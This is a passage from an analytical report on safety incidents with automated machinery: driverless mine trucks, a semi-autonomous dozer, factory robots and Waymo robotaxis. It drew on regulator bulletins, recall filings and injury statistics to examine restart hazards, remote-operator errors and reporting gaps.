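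*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021. Of these, 53 involved haul trucks and eight involved drill rigs.

### An intersection that existed only in the software

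On a night shift in August 2014, a control-room operator at an open-pit mine directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to position itself under an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. A water cart, a tanker that sprays the roads, was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck would turn and tried to get clear on seeing it, but the two vehicles collided. The collision caused minor injuries to the driver and significant damage to the truck.

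WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* lists three direct causes: the paths of the truck and the water cart crossed; staff had released the loop for use in the control system without marking it on the ground or telling drivers about it; and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time after it detected the water cart. At that speed, a truck braking at an assumed 2 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop, plus 11 metres for every second before the brakes take effect.

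The contributory causes were poor control over changes to the road layout and the driver's incomplete knowledge of the truck's path. The water cart had a screen for monitoring that path, but a driver at night can't watch the road and a screen at once. Other entries in the database suggest this is a general weakness. One driver was zooming out on the screen to find a truck's permission line when the truck's headlights turned towards him. Another had a near miss while looking at a screen mounted between the front seats.

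The truck seems to have worked as designed, following its map correctly and braking for the obstacle. The map did not match the ground, which makes this a failure of data and procedure, as at Minab. Here, though, the software showed a change that had not yet been made on the ground, while at Minab it was out of date. Someone could have caught the problem by driving the route before releasing it.

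### Trucks that started again

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* concerns how driverless trucks behave when they lose their wireless link. On 29 December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at another open pit in the state, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff assumed that both had lost their link and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive the trucks away manually.

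The two trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their links, not because they had lost their own. The system was maintaining a safety bubble that blocked the trucks' way. This put them in "exception mode", in which the brakes are on but the last command remains active. When staff deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, its bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped aside as the truck went past.

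*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the regulator then called the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), lists the direct causes. The operators tried to board trucks that were not under their control, they did not realise that the trucks were in exception mode, and removing the bubble let the trucks resume. Contributory causes included confusion about how the trucks behave in each mode, little redundancy in the network, and the ability of staff to override functions meant as critical safety controls. The operators had not looked at the lights that show a truck's mode, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Earlier communication faults may also have made people less alert to the danger, as repeated resets may have done on the Gettysburg.

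A truck waiting for a bubble to clear looks almost the same from the ground as one that someone has suspended for boarding, because both are standing still with their brakes on. In this case, only the indicator lights visibly differed, and misreading them could have killed someone. The operators on the drone boat's tow in California had a similar problem with a mode they could not easily see.

DMIRS told mines to review their boarding procedures and base them on the manufacturer's recommendations. It said mines should train and assess staff, watch them at work to check that they follow the procedure, and assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control. It also said mines should define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and make these recognisable in the field. Mines also need robust networks, according to DMIRS, and should consider moving stranded trucks by remote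 control so that nobody has to board them.

Most of this is training and procedure. A stronger remedy would be to keep a truck stopped after any fault until a person confirms that the area is clear. But networks in mines drop out often, and sending someone to the truck each time would hold up production and put more people on foot near the trucks. A reasonable compromise might be to allow automatic restarts after short interruptions but block them once anyone has set out to recover a truck.

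Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that all the systems functioned as designed. The design was still at fault, because it included an automatic restart that depended on something happening to a different vehicle, out of the operators' sight. A risk analysis that only considers what happens if each part breaks would catch the failed trailer, but it could easily miss the hazard created when staff deactivated the last vehicle, because nothing broke then.

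### Two more restarts after a lost link

Ten months before the boarding incident, on 11 February 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue Metals Group's Christmas Creek iron ore mine. The trade-press article *Not so autonomous* links the collision to a wi-fi dropout between the truck and the control centre. According to a newspaper account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the truck stopped when it lost contact. When the wi-fi came back, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and it stayed where it was before eventually reversing.

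Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision was not the result of any failure of the autonomous haulage system, and that the company's driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres. Her denial is hard to accept unless "the system" is defined very narrowly. If it includes the wi-fi, part of it failed; otherwise, the trucks must cope with wi-fi dropouts, and this truck apparently didn't. Gaines may have meant that a person overrode the truck after its lidar had held it back, which would be consistent with the newspaper account, but Fortescue has not published enough to tell. The distance is good evidence that collisions are rare in ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about restarts, which make up almost none of those kilometres.

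AMSJ's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry* reports that Rio Tinto used similar language about its driverless trains, saying their systems had "worked as required" when one derailed. Such a statement may help a company decide whether the supplier is to blame, but it is not enough to judge whether it is safe to stand near the machine.

In August 2023 a link failed at a coal mine in Queensland. The operator of a crewed excavator lowered the bucket to the ground and got out of the cab. The link returned while the operator was getting back in, and a driverless truck already lined up for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom away in time, and the truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder. In its *Incident periodical* (2023), the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart after an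 outage, and whether anyone must first confirm by radio that operators on the circuit are ready.

*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella and reports two assessments of the incident. Jacques le Roux, the chief inspector of coal mines, said it involved no equipment defects. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called it a failure in safety systems. The two statements are compatible and together rather damning, because if there is no defect to repair, the same sequence can happen again until someone changes the restart rules. Western Australia had published its bulletin on the boarding incident more than two years earlier.

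Restarting a truck by hand can also be dangerous. In October 2018 a worker recovering a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp drove it up the slope into the path of another. The recovered truck's positioning unit had not yet begun to broadcast, so the other truck received no information about it, and the worker had no sign that the unit was still starting up. People also continue to board driverless trucks without the required safeguards. A worker who had come to lubricate one did so in December 2025, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025).

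### Rain at Jimblebar

In March 2019 a fast-moving storm crossed BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. An empty driverless truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, and nobody was in either. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that BHP confirmed the weather had changed so suddenly that it had not slowed the fleet. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated.

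The trucks could not detect a wet road. They had traction control but relied on people to enter a lower speed limit for the affected area. A driver would have seen the rain, slowed down and warned the other drivers. Only people could tell that the road was outside the trucks' safe operating conditions, and some of those people were in distant control rooms in Perth.

The regulator's database contains ten incidents of this kind. In July 2017 a driverless truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction, because someone had put too much water on the road. The truck braked, slid and came to rest against a bank of earth. Engineers who analysed its data found that it had "operated as designed". This was accurate, but it does little to excuse the mine, because the design relied on people remembering to set speed limits on wet roads. Every open pit waters its roads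 and gets some rain, so trucks will sometimes drive on wet roads where nobody has set a limit.

It is less clear whether driverless trucks slide more often than crewed ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that nobody knows, but they also quote a study of Jimblebar which found that driverless trucks lost traction more often there, partly because they braked hard for sudden obstacles and could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. In the last week of February 2026, one loaded driverless truck slid into the oncoming lane and another spun 90 degrees, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026).

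### The dozer at Wilpinjong

*Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), by the New South Wales Resources Regulator, is the fullest public account of a mining accident of this kind. It is based on a joint investigation by the regulator, mine owner Peabody Energy, and workers' representatives.

At the Wilpinjong coal mine, bulldozers pushed rock along parallel lanes called slots. An operator in a trailer steered the first push in each slot by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it up to 12 times by itself. A crewed excavator worked behind the slots, at the foot of a rock wall. Staff were supposed to keep a bank of earth between the excavator and the dozers.

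On 27 May 2019 the excavator's operator came back from a meal break believing that all three dozers had moved to the southern end. One was still working in slot 16, further north. The operator had discussed the afternoon's plan with the dozer team, but they had not gone over each dozer's location. The excavator worked its way south behind a bank that hid the dozers, then passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16. The dozer reversed into the 120-tonne excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the rock, and hit it several more times while trying to reach its programmed coordinates. The dozer stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, once its tracks had slipped for five seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

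The regulator said the dozer stopped "as programmed". The program checked for slipping tracks, a sign that a dozer is stuck, but could not detect that the dozer was pushing a vehicle with a person in it. The trainee supervising the dozers was dealing with a fault on another one and saw this dozer only in small camera views at the side of the screen.

The excavator lacked the positioning unit that the dozers used, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system. Even if that system had been working, its alarm probably would not have sounded, because it was designed to go off when a vehicle crossed the boundary of the dozers' area, and the excavator had been inside the area all along. Supervisors had also not noticed the gap in the bank.

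Before the accident, the mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible control in its risk assessment, but managers decided that it was not reasonably practicable. The mine had installed it by the time the regulator published its findings in October, a little over four months after the accident, which suggests that it had been practicable earlier. An excavator with the new equipment triggers an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. Workers in the area also carry a device that can stop every dozer within 400 metres.

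A semi-autonomous dozer rammed an occupied excavator at a mine, although the dozer's software worked as programmed and a preliminary assessment found no material breach of safety law. The mine had gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four by 2018, but its risk assessment did not consider whether more machines and more frequent moves needed more protection. The NSW Resources Regulator suggests that mines ask "why not?" about an extra safeguard instead of asking why they should add it.

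### Whether driverless trucks are safer

Trucks with drivers have accidents too. In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland coal mines reported 25 collisions or unplanned movements in which a driver had briefly fallen asleep, and most of the drivers were in dump trucks. A driverless truck also has nobody in the cab who could be hurt. A worker nearby was the only witness when lightning struck a driverless truck in Western Australia in January 2018 and a tyre exploded, wrecking parts of the cab.

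Company figures suggest that driverless trucks have far fewer collisions than crewed ones. Rio Tinto recorded about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at sites with driverless trucks and 2.76 at sites without them. BHP reports 75 per cent fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines with crewed trucks. Sites differ in other ways, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out about Rio Tinto, but those differences probably don't explain all of Rio Tinto's tenfold gap.

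With a broader definition of an incident, the difference between crewed and driverless trucks can be small. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared 998 incidents at one Western Australian mine. Crewed trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, a difference of only 11 per cent. The most common hazard was driver awareness for crewed trucks and road conditions for driverless ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, citing related work by Pascoe at Jimblebar, report that the overall rate there fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the same years. A rate that fell from 590 can't average 968 or 866, so the two analyses must count different things. The safest conclusion is that automation greatly reduces some kinds of collision and introduces other incidents that crewed trucks seldom have.

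### Factory robots and the person still inside

Factories have had the same problem for longer. On 21 September 2026, workers at the Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong, South Korea, were testing a machine that stacks export products on pallets. According to *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), staff stopped the machine after it developed a fault, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave. They then restarted it without noticing that a contractor's employee, a man in his forties, was still inside tidying products on a pallet. The machine crushed his upper body. He had surgery for a fractured spine and died four days later, after what the company described as sepsis and acute kidney failure.

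Police and the labour ministry were investigating whether the company was negligent and whether it broke safety law. The ministry ordered work at the site to stop on the day the man died, which was after the day of the accident. The machine restarted because someone gave a restart command, and nothing in the published account suggests a software error.

The usual safeguard is lockout. Before entering, each worker puts a personal padlock on the machine's power switch and keeps the key, so nobody can restore power until the last person has come out. Telling people to leave is much weaker because it depends on everyone hearing and obeying, and on someone checking. The gate interlock described in the opening section has a similar weakness, because a reset button outside the fence protects a person inside only if whoever presses it can see the whole area.

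Lockout is harder when workers need the power on to do the job. In March 2018 a 63-year-old worker in the United States entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and its arm came down and killed them. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces this account from the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Robots usually have a slow manual mode for such checks, in which the arm moves only while a person holds down a switch. The OSHA summary does not explain why the worker could be inside the cell while the robots were running normally.

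Making one machine safe may also leave nearby machines running. In June 2021 a worker was repairing an automated guided vehicle, a driverless cart with forks for moving goods, when another one struck the worker and broke their leg, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*.

These cases and the mining incidents have much in common:

| Case | Why the machine had stopped | What set it moving again | Who was exposed |
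|---|---|---|---|
| US factory, March 2018 | Sensor repair | Operator restarted it at the worker's request | Worker who entered a robot's area |
| Christmas Creek, February 2019 | Lost link | Unclear, after the link returned | Nobody |
| Western Australian mine, December 2019 | Other vehicles had lost their link | Staff deactivated the last of those vehicles | Two operators boarding |
| Goonyella, August 2023 | Lost link | The link returned | Excavator operator returning to the cab |
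| Ottogi SF, September 2026 | Fault during a test | Staff restarted it | Worker still inside |

When a machine stops, someone has to approach it to find out why. In the four cases with a person at risk, whoever or whatever restarted the machine had no reliable information about where that person was. Testing the machine in normal operation would not reveal this problem. Testers would have to stop it in every way it can stop, send someone in, and then restart it by restoring the link, clearing the fault or pressing the button.

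The earliest robot deaths fit the pattern too. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, describes how Robert Williams died at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979 after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because of a fault in the inventory system. Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 after he jumped a safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, and his colleagues didn't know how to stop it. Posch attributes such shortcuts to human nature, but people also climb fences because going through the gate stops production, and designers can do something about that.

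### Counting deaths and injuries

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the US government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 cases the robot was one fixed in place, and in 32 the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the record described the maintenance, most had been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

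The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second. At least part of this increase probably reflects better records rather than a growing danger. The census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the share of records that identify the type of robot also rose, from 53 to 91 per cent.

NIOSH had earlier counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The later count covers a longer period but has fewer deaths, so the two must differ in what they include. Layne notes that there is no clear definition of a robot, and the census has no separate code for one. By either count, robots kill at most about two or three Americans a year. Deaths stayed roughly level while annual robot installations worldwide grew from 50,000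 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen.

Injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's insurance claims by keyword, had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 possible cases, and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. About 85 per cent of these involved only medical costs or no more than seven days off work. Around a fifth were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts into a robot, which could have happened without the robot moving unexpectedly.

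Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, but the data cover only about two-thirds of the state's workers, and some employers insure themselves. If more car makers insured themselves, claims would fall even if safety did not improve. Suresh and colleagues also cite a study of OSHA's severe-injury reports that found 77 robot-related incidents from 2015 to 2022.

### Programmed robots and learned models

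Almost all of these machines follow routes or movements that people programmed. Layne judged that most of the deaths he found involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat a fixed sequence. The driverless trucks in the Australian reports drive on mapped roads. These accidents therefore provide evidence about automation but very little about learned models.

Neither American study recorded whether a learned model controlled the robot. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, before companies began trying out humanoid robots in factories in any number. The Ohio study classifies about three-quarters of its claims as involving collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. But its examples include welding and moving materials, so the category does not single out newer or more intelligent machines. These counts therefore cannot show whether humanoids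 or robots with learned models are more dangerous than older robots.

A conventional robot arm has brakes that hold it in place when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power may drop it onto the person next to it. The worker who died in 2018 had watched two full cycles before stepping in. Watching a programmed robot gives at least some idea of what it will do next. With a learned model, the third cycle may differ from the first two even when nothing is wrong, so watching would offer less protection. But a model that could reliably tell a tumbleweed from a truck would spare driverless trucks some of the hard braking that makes them slide. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a warning that systems with machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new engineering methods.

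### What the bulletins add, and what they leave out

The press reported on the collisions at Christmas Creek and Jimblebar, where big companies' trucks hit each other and no one was in danger. The incident in which two operators nearly went under a truck is known mainly because the regulator wrote about it. The regulator's original database entry wrongly said the trucks had lost communication, and the correct explanation came in the bulletin almost 17 months after the event. Regulators also record causes that seldom make the news, such as unmarked roads, a gap in a bank of earth or a screen in the wrong place.

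But a regulator's account is sometimes the less detailed one. The Western Australian database describes the Christmas Creek collision in one sentence, which doesn't mention wi-fi. According to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, the department said it would review the company's investigation before deciding on further action.

The bulletins also tend to leave out the names of mines. Western Australia does not identify the mine where the truck hit the water cart, and Queensland did not name Goonyella. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report, but it also hides repeated accidents at the same mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine in the water-cart collision as Jimblebar, where the trucks collided in the rain five years later. Someone who read only the bulletins would not learn that both collisions happened there.

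Coverage varies by country. Haight and Burgess-Limerick could get detailed incident reports only from Australia, which had 706 of the world's roughly 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022. By July 2026 one Chinese company, CiDi, had more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles in quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do* (Nordqvist, 2026). A search of almost 92,000 US mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none involving automated mining equipment, though dozens involved ordinary machines that someone had switched into the wrong mode. Reporting rules also vary. British Columbia requires mines to report any unexpected or uncontrolled movement of equipment (Government of British Columbia, 2023), so its totals are not comparable with those of a regulator that asks only for serious events.

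Public figures on factory robots cover deaths, serious injuries and insurance claims, so they usually leave out near misses, such as a worker jumping clear of a robot arm. NIOSH has acknowledged that injury data systems lack detail on how robot incidents happen, and it relies on investigations of individual cases to fill the gap, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

Hardly any of these sources measure exposure, meaning how often people are in a position to get hurt. Even the companies' rates per truck hour can mislead. Suppose a driverless truck runs for 6,000 hours a year, and workers approach it 50 times after a fault, for five minutes each time. They are near it for about four hours. A rate per truck hour would spread the danger of those four hours over all 6,000, making it look about 1,400 times smaller than it is for a worker near the truck.

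## Recalls and federal investigations of robotaxis

Robotaxis are edge deployments that carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic. In the United States, outsiders can follow their failures more closely than those of mine trucks or drone boats. Operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road vehicles, and must file a public report when they recall vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers, can also open its own inquiry. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Software in each Waymo car drives it, and remote staff answer questions that the software sends them.

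### What operators must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or ordinary cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed together. In April 2025 the agency eased the order, effective 16 June. The reporting deadline went from one day to five, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some minor crashes no longer have to be reported, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reports that companies also no longer have to file at least one report a month. A month without a report could therefore mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

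The longer deadline seems fairly harmless. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). A more serious limitation is that the order covers only crashes. If a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the order doesn't require its operator to report the violation. NHTSA learned of Waymo's trouble with school buses from the news.

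### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must wait until it has finished. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus stopped this way, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

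NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. The car then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, near students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October on the basis of one video. It thought that earlier cases were likely because Waymo's software had driven 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week.

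School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The city's school district released video of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Waymo later explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a long-standing feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way. The rules to wait for a school bus and to avoid blocking it were each sensible, but the software gave priority to the wrong one.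 Regression testing was the check most likely to catch this error.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it also wrote to the school district. The district said the letter assured it that updates were in place, but that five more violations followed. In one, a car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

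Those five violations are weaker evidence that the fix failed than the district believed. All of them happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars may still have been running the old software. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence. By then every car had the update, and the district concluded that the new programming had not resolved the issue, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

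NHTSA's director of defect investigations had asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during school hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall, said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and declined to suspend service (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo also tested its software on Austin's school buses that month, but one day of correct stops can't rule out a fault that appears once in several hundred encounters. By mid-January the district had counted 24 illegal passes (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

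### The wrong answer on 12 January

One of the new violations had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident from video. Just before eight on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was heading east on an Austin street with two through lanes each way. A school bus on the other side had stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

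A Waymo car asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, as did a car behind it, without a crash. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

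People drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. The software had behaved correctly until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained what the agent could see or how long the agent had to look. NHTSA had already demanded this kind of information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asks for the criteria that remote staff use at school buses and for video of their involvement. The request warns of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond.

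The recall could not have prevented this violation. Its remedy stops the software from ranking "don't block the bus" above "wait for the bus", but here the car moved because an agent had said the bus had no active signals. Other violations may also have had other causes, since Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software fault, while Austin alone counted 19 violations over roughly the same period.

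A more cautious design would keep the car stopped whenever the software detects a possible school bus, and would require a second opinion before a remote agent could release it. Most school buses move on within a minute or two, so the extra wait would be short.

### The San Francisco power cut

Three weeks earlier, the remote staff had been a weak point for a different reason, because they could not answer fast enough. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

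Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to the company's account, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but many sent requests at about the same time, and some waited in the road while the requests piled up.

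When cars send requests faster than staff can answer them, delays keep growing. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and five come in, hardly any car waits long. If the rate triples to 15, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and the last faces a 15-minute delay. A trial with one car at one dark signal would miss this problem. Testers would need to simulate a whole fleet in a blackout, with a realistic number of people answering requests.

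Stopping was a poor safe state when many robotaxis did it together, as it was for the drone boats that idled in May 2025. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system which treats each car separately may struggle to decide which to move first. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It then announced an update to help them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This should shorten the queue by removing some human checks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, which Waymo did not include in its account.

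### How a software recall works

In a recall of ordinary cars, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer for a free repair. Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, so it had no owners to notify. It had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall on 10 December, so no repairs remained. The filing mainly served as a public record of the safety defect and the company's response.

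Waymo also made all the decisions. One internal committee ordered the fix, and a separate internal board later decided that the problem called for a recall. In its report Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the update but does not describe the tests. NHTSA does not approve such software before a company installs it. The agency can check whether a recall has reached every car, but the problem can remain even after it has.

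If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. On 6 November 2026, nearly a year after the update, it opened one into the school-bus recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to a new or wider recall.

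Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it covers most of a year. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next ten, the rate would have fallen by 70 per cent, from 20 a month to six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders know that the problem continued after the fix but can't calculate whether it became less frequent.

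NHTSA probably knows of many cases that the public does not. Austin's published count lists 19 violations before the rollout of the fix ended and five between then and mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) adds one on 25 March, and Claims Journal reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Even if all six came after the fix, the earlier cases would outnumber the later ones. To find a majority after the fix, NHTSA must have either used other records, perhaps Waymo's own, or left out some of Austin's early cases.

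Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Several months without a citation would be decent evidence of improvement in Austin, where the school buses have cameras and the school district is watching closely. It would mean little in most cities, because somebody has to notice a violation before a citation can be issued.

### Restricting the cars instead

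Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, but its conditions for resuming differed. In April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. This time the company restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes, and it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June with new software.

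The other problem was flooding. On 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one when it filed the report in May.

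Both restrictions narrowed the cars' operating conditions. This is cruder than improving the software but easier to trust, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction for about eight hours on school days, and Waymo refused. Waymo would have lost the morning and evening rush hours in Austin, and it may also have thought its cars were safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

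### Safer overall and worse at one task

Waymo's safety record is the main argument for keeping its cars on the road. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, WBHM reported. But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, says he thinks Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. A better one would require knowing how often the cars encounter stopped school buses, a number NHTSA has requested from Waymo.

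Both claims could be true, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of driving. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. If robotaxis had ten times as many crashes at stopped school buses and 80 per cent fewer everywhere else, they would have about 210 injury crashes over the same distance.

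| Injury crashes | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 1 | 10 |
| Everywhere else | 999 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 |

The robotaxis' overall advantage would fall only from 80 to 79 per cent. In practice the violations would affect the injury figures even less, because passing a school bus seldom injures anyone. In its recall, Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

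Waymo also pointed out in the recall report that its sensors kept working while the cars drove past the buses. That is an advantage over a distracted driver, but sensors can't see through a bus, and the law makes drivers stop for school buses because children may step out from behind them. In Santa Monica, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, which would have removed at least seven-eighths of its kinetic energy, and she reported minor injuries. The fast braking probably helped a great deal, but it did not prevent the collision.

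Koopman also argues that if a software release introduced the fault, miles driven before it are poor evidence about the new version. Waymo's cars had driven their first 100 million miles before the August release.

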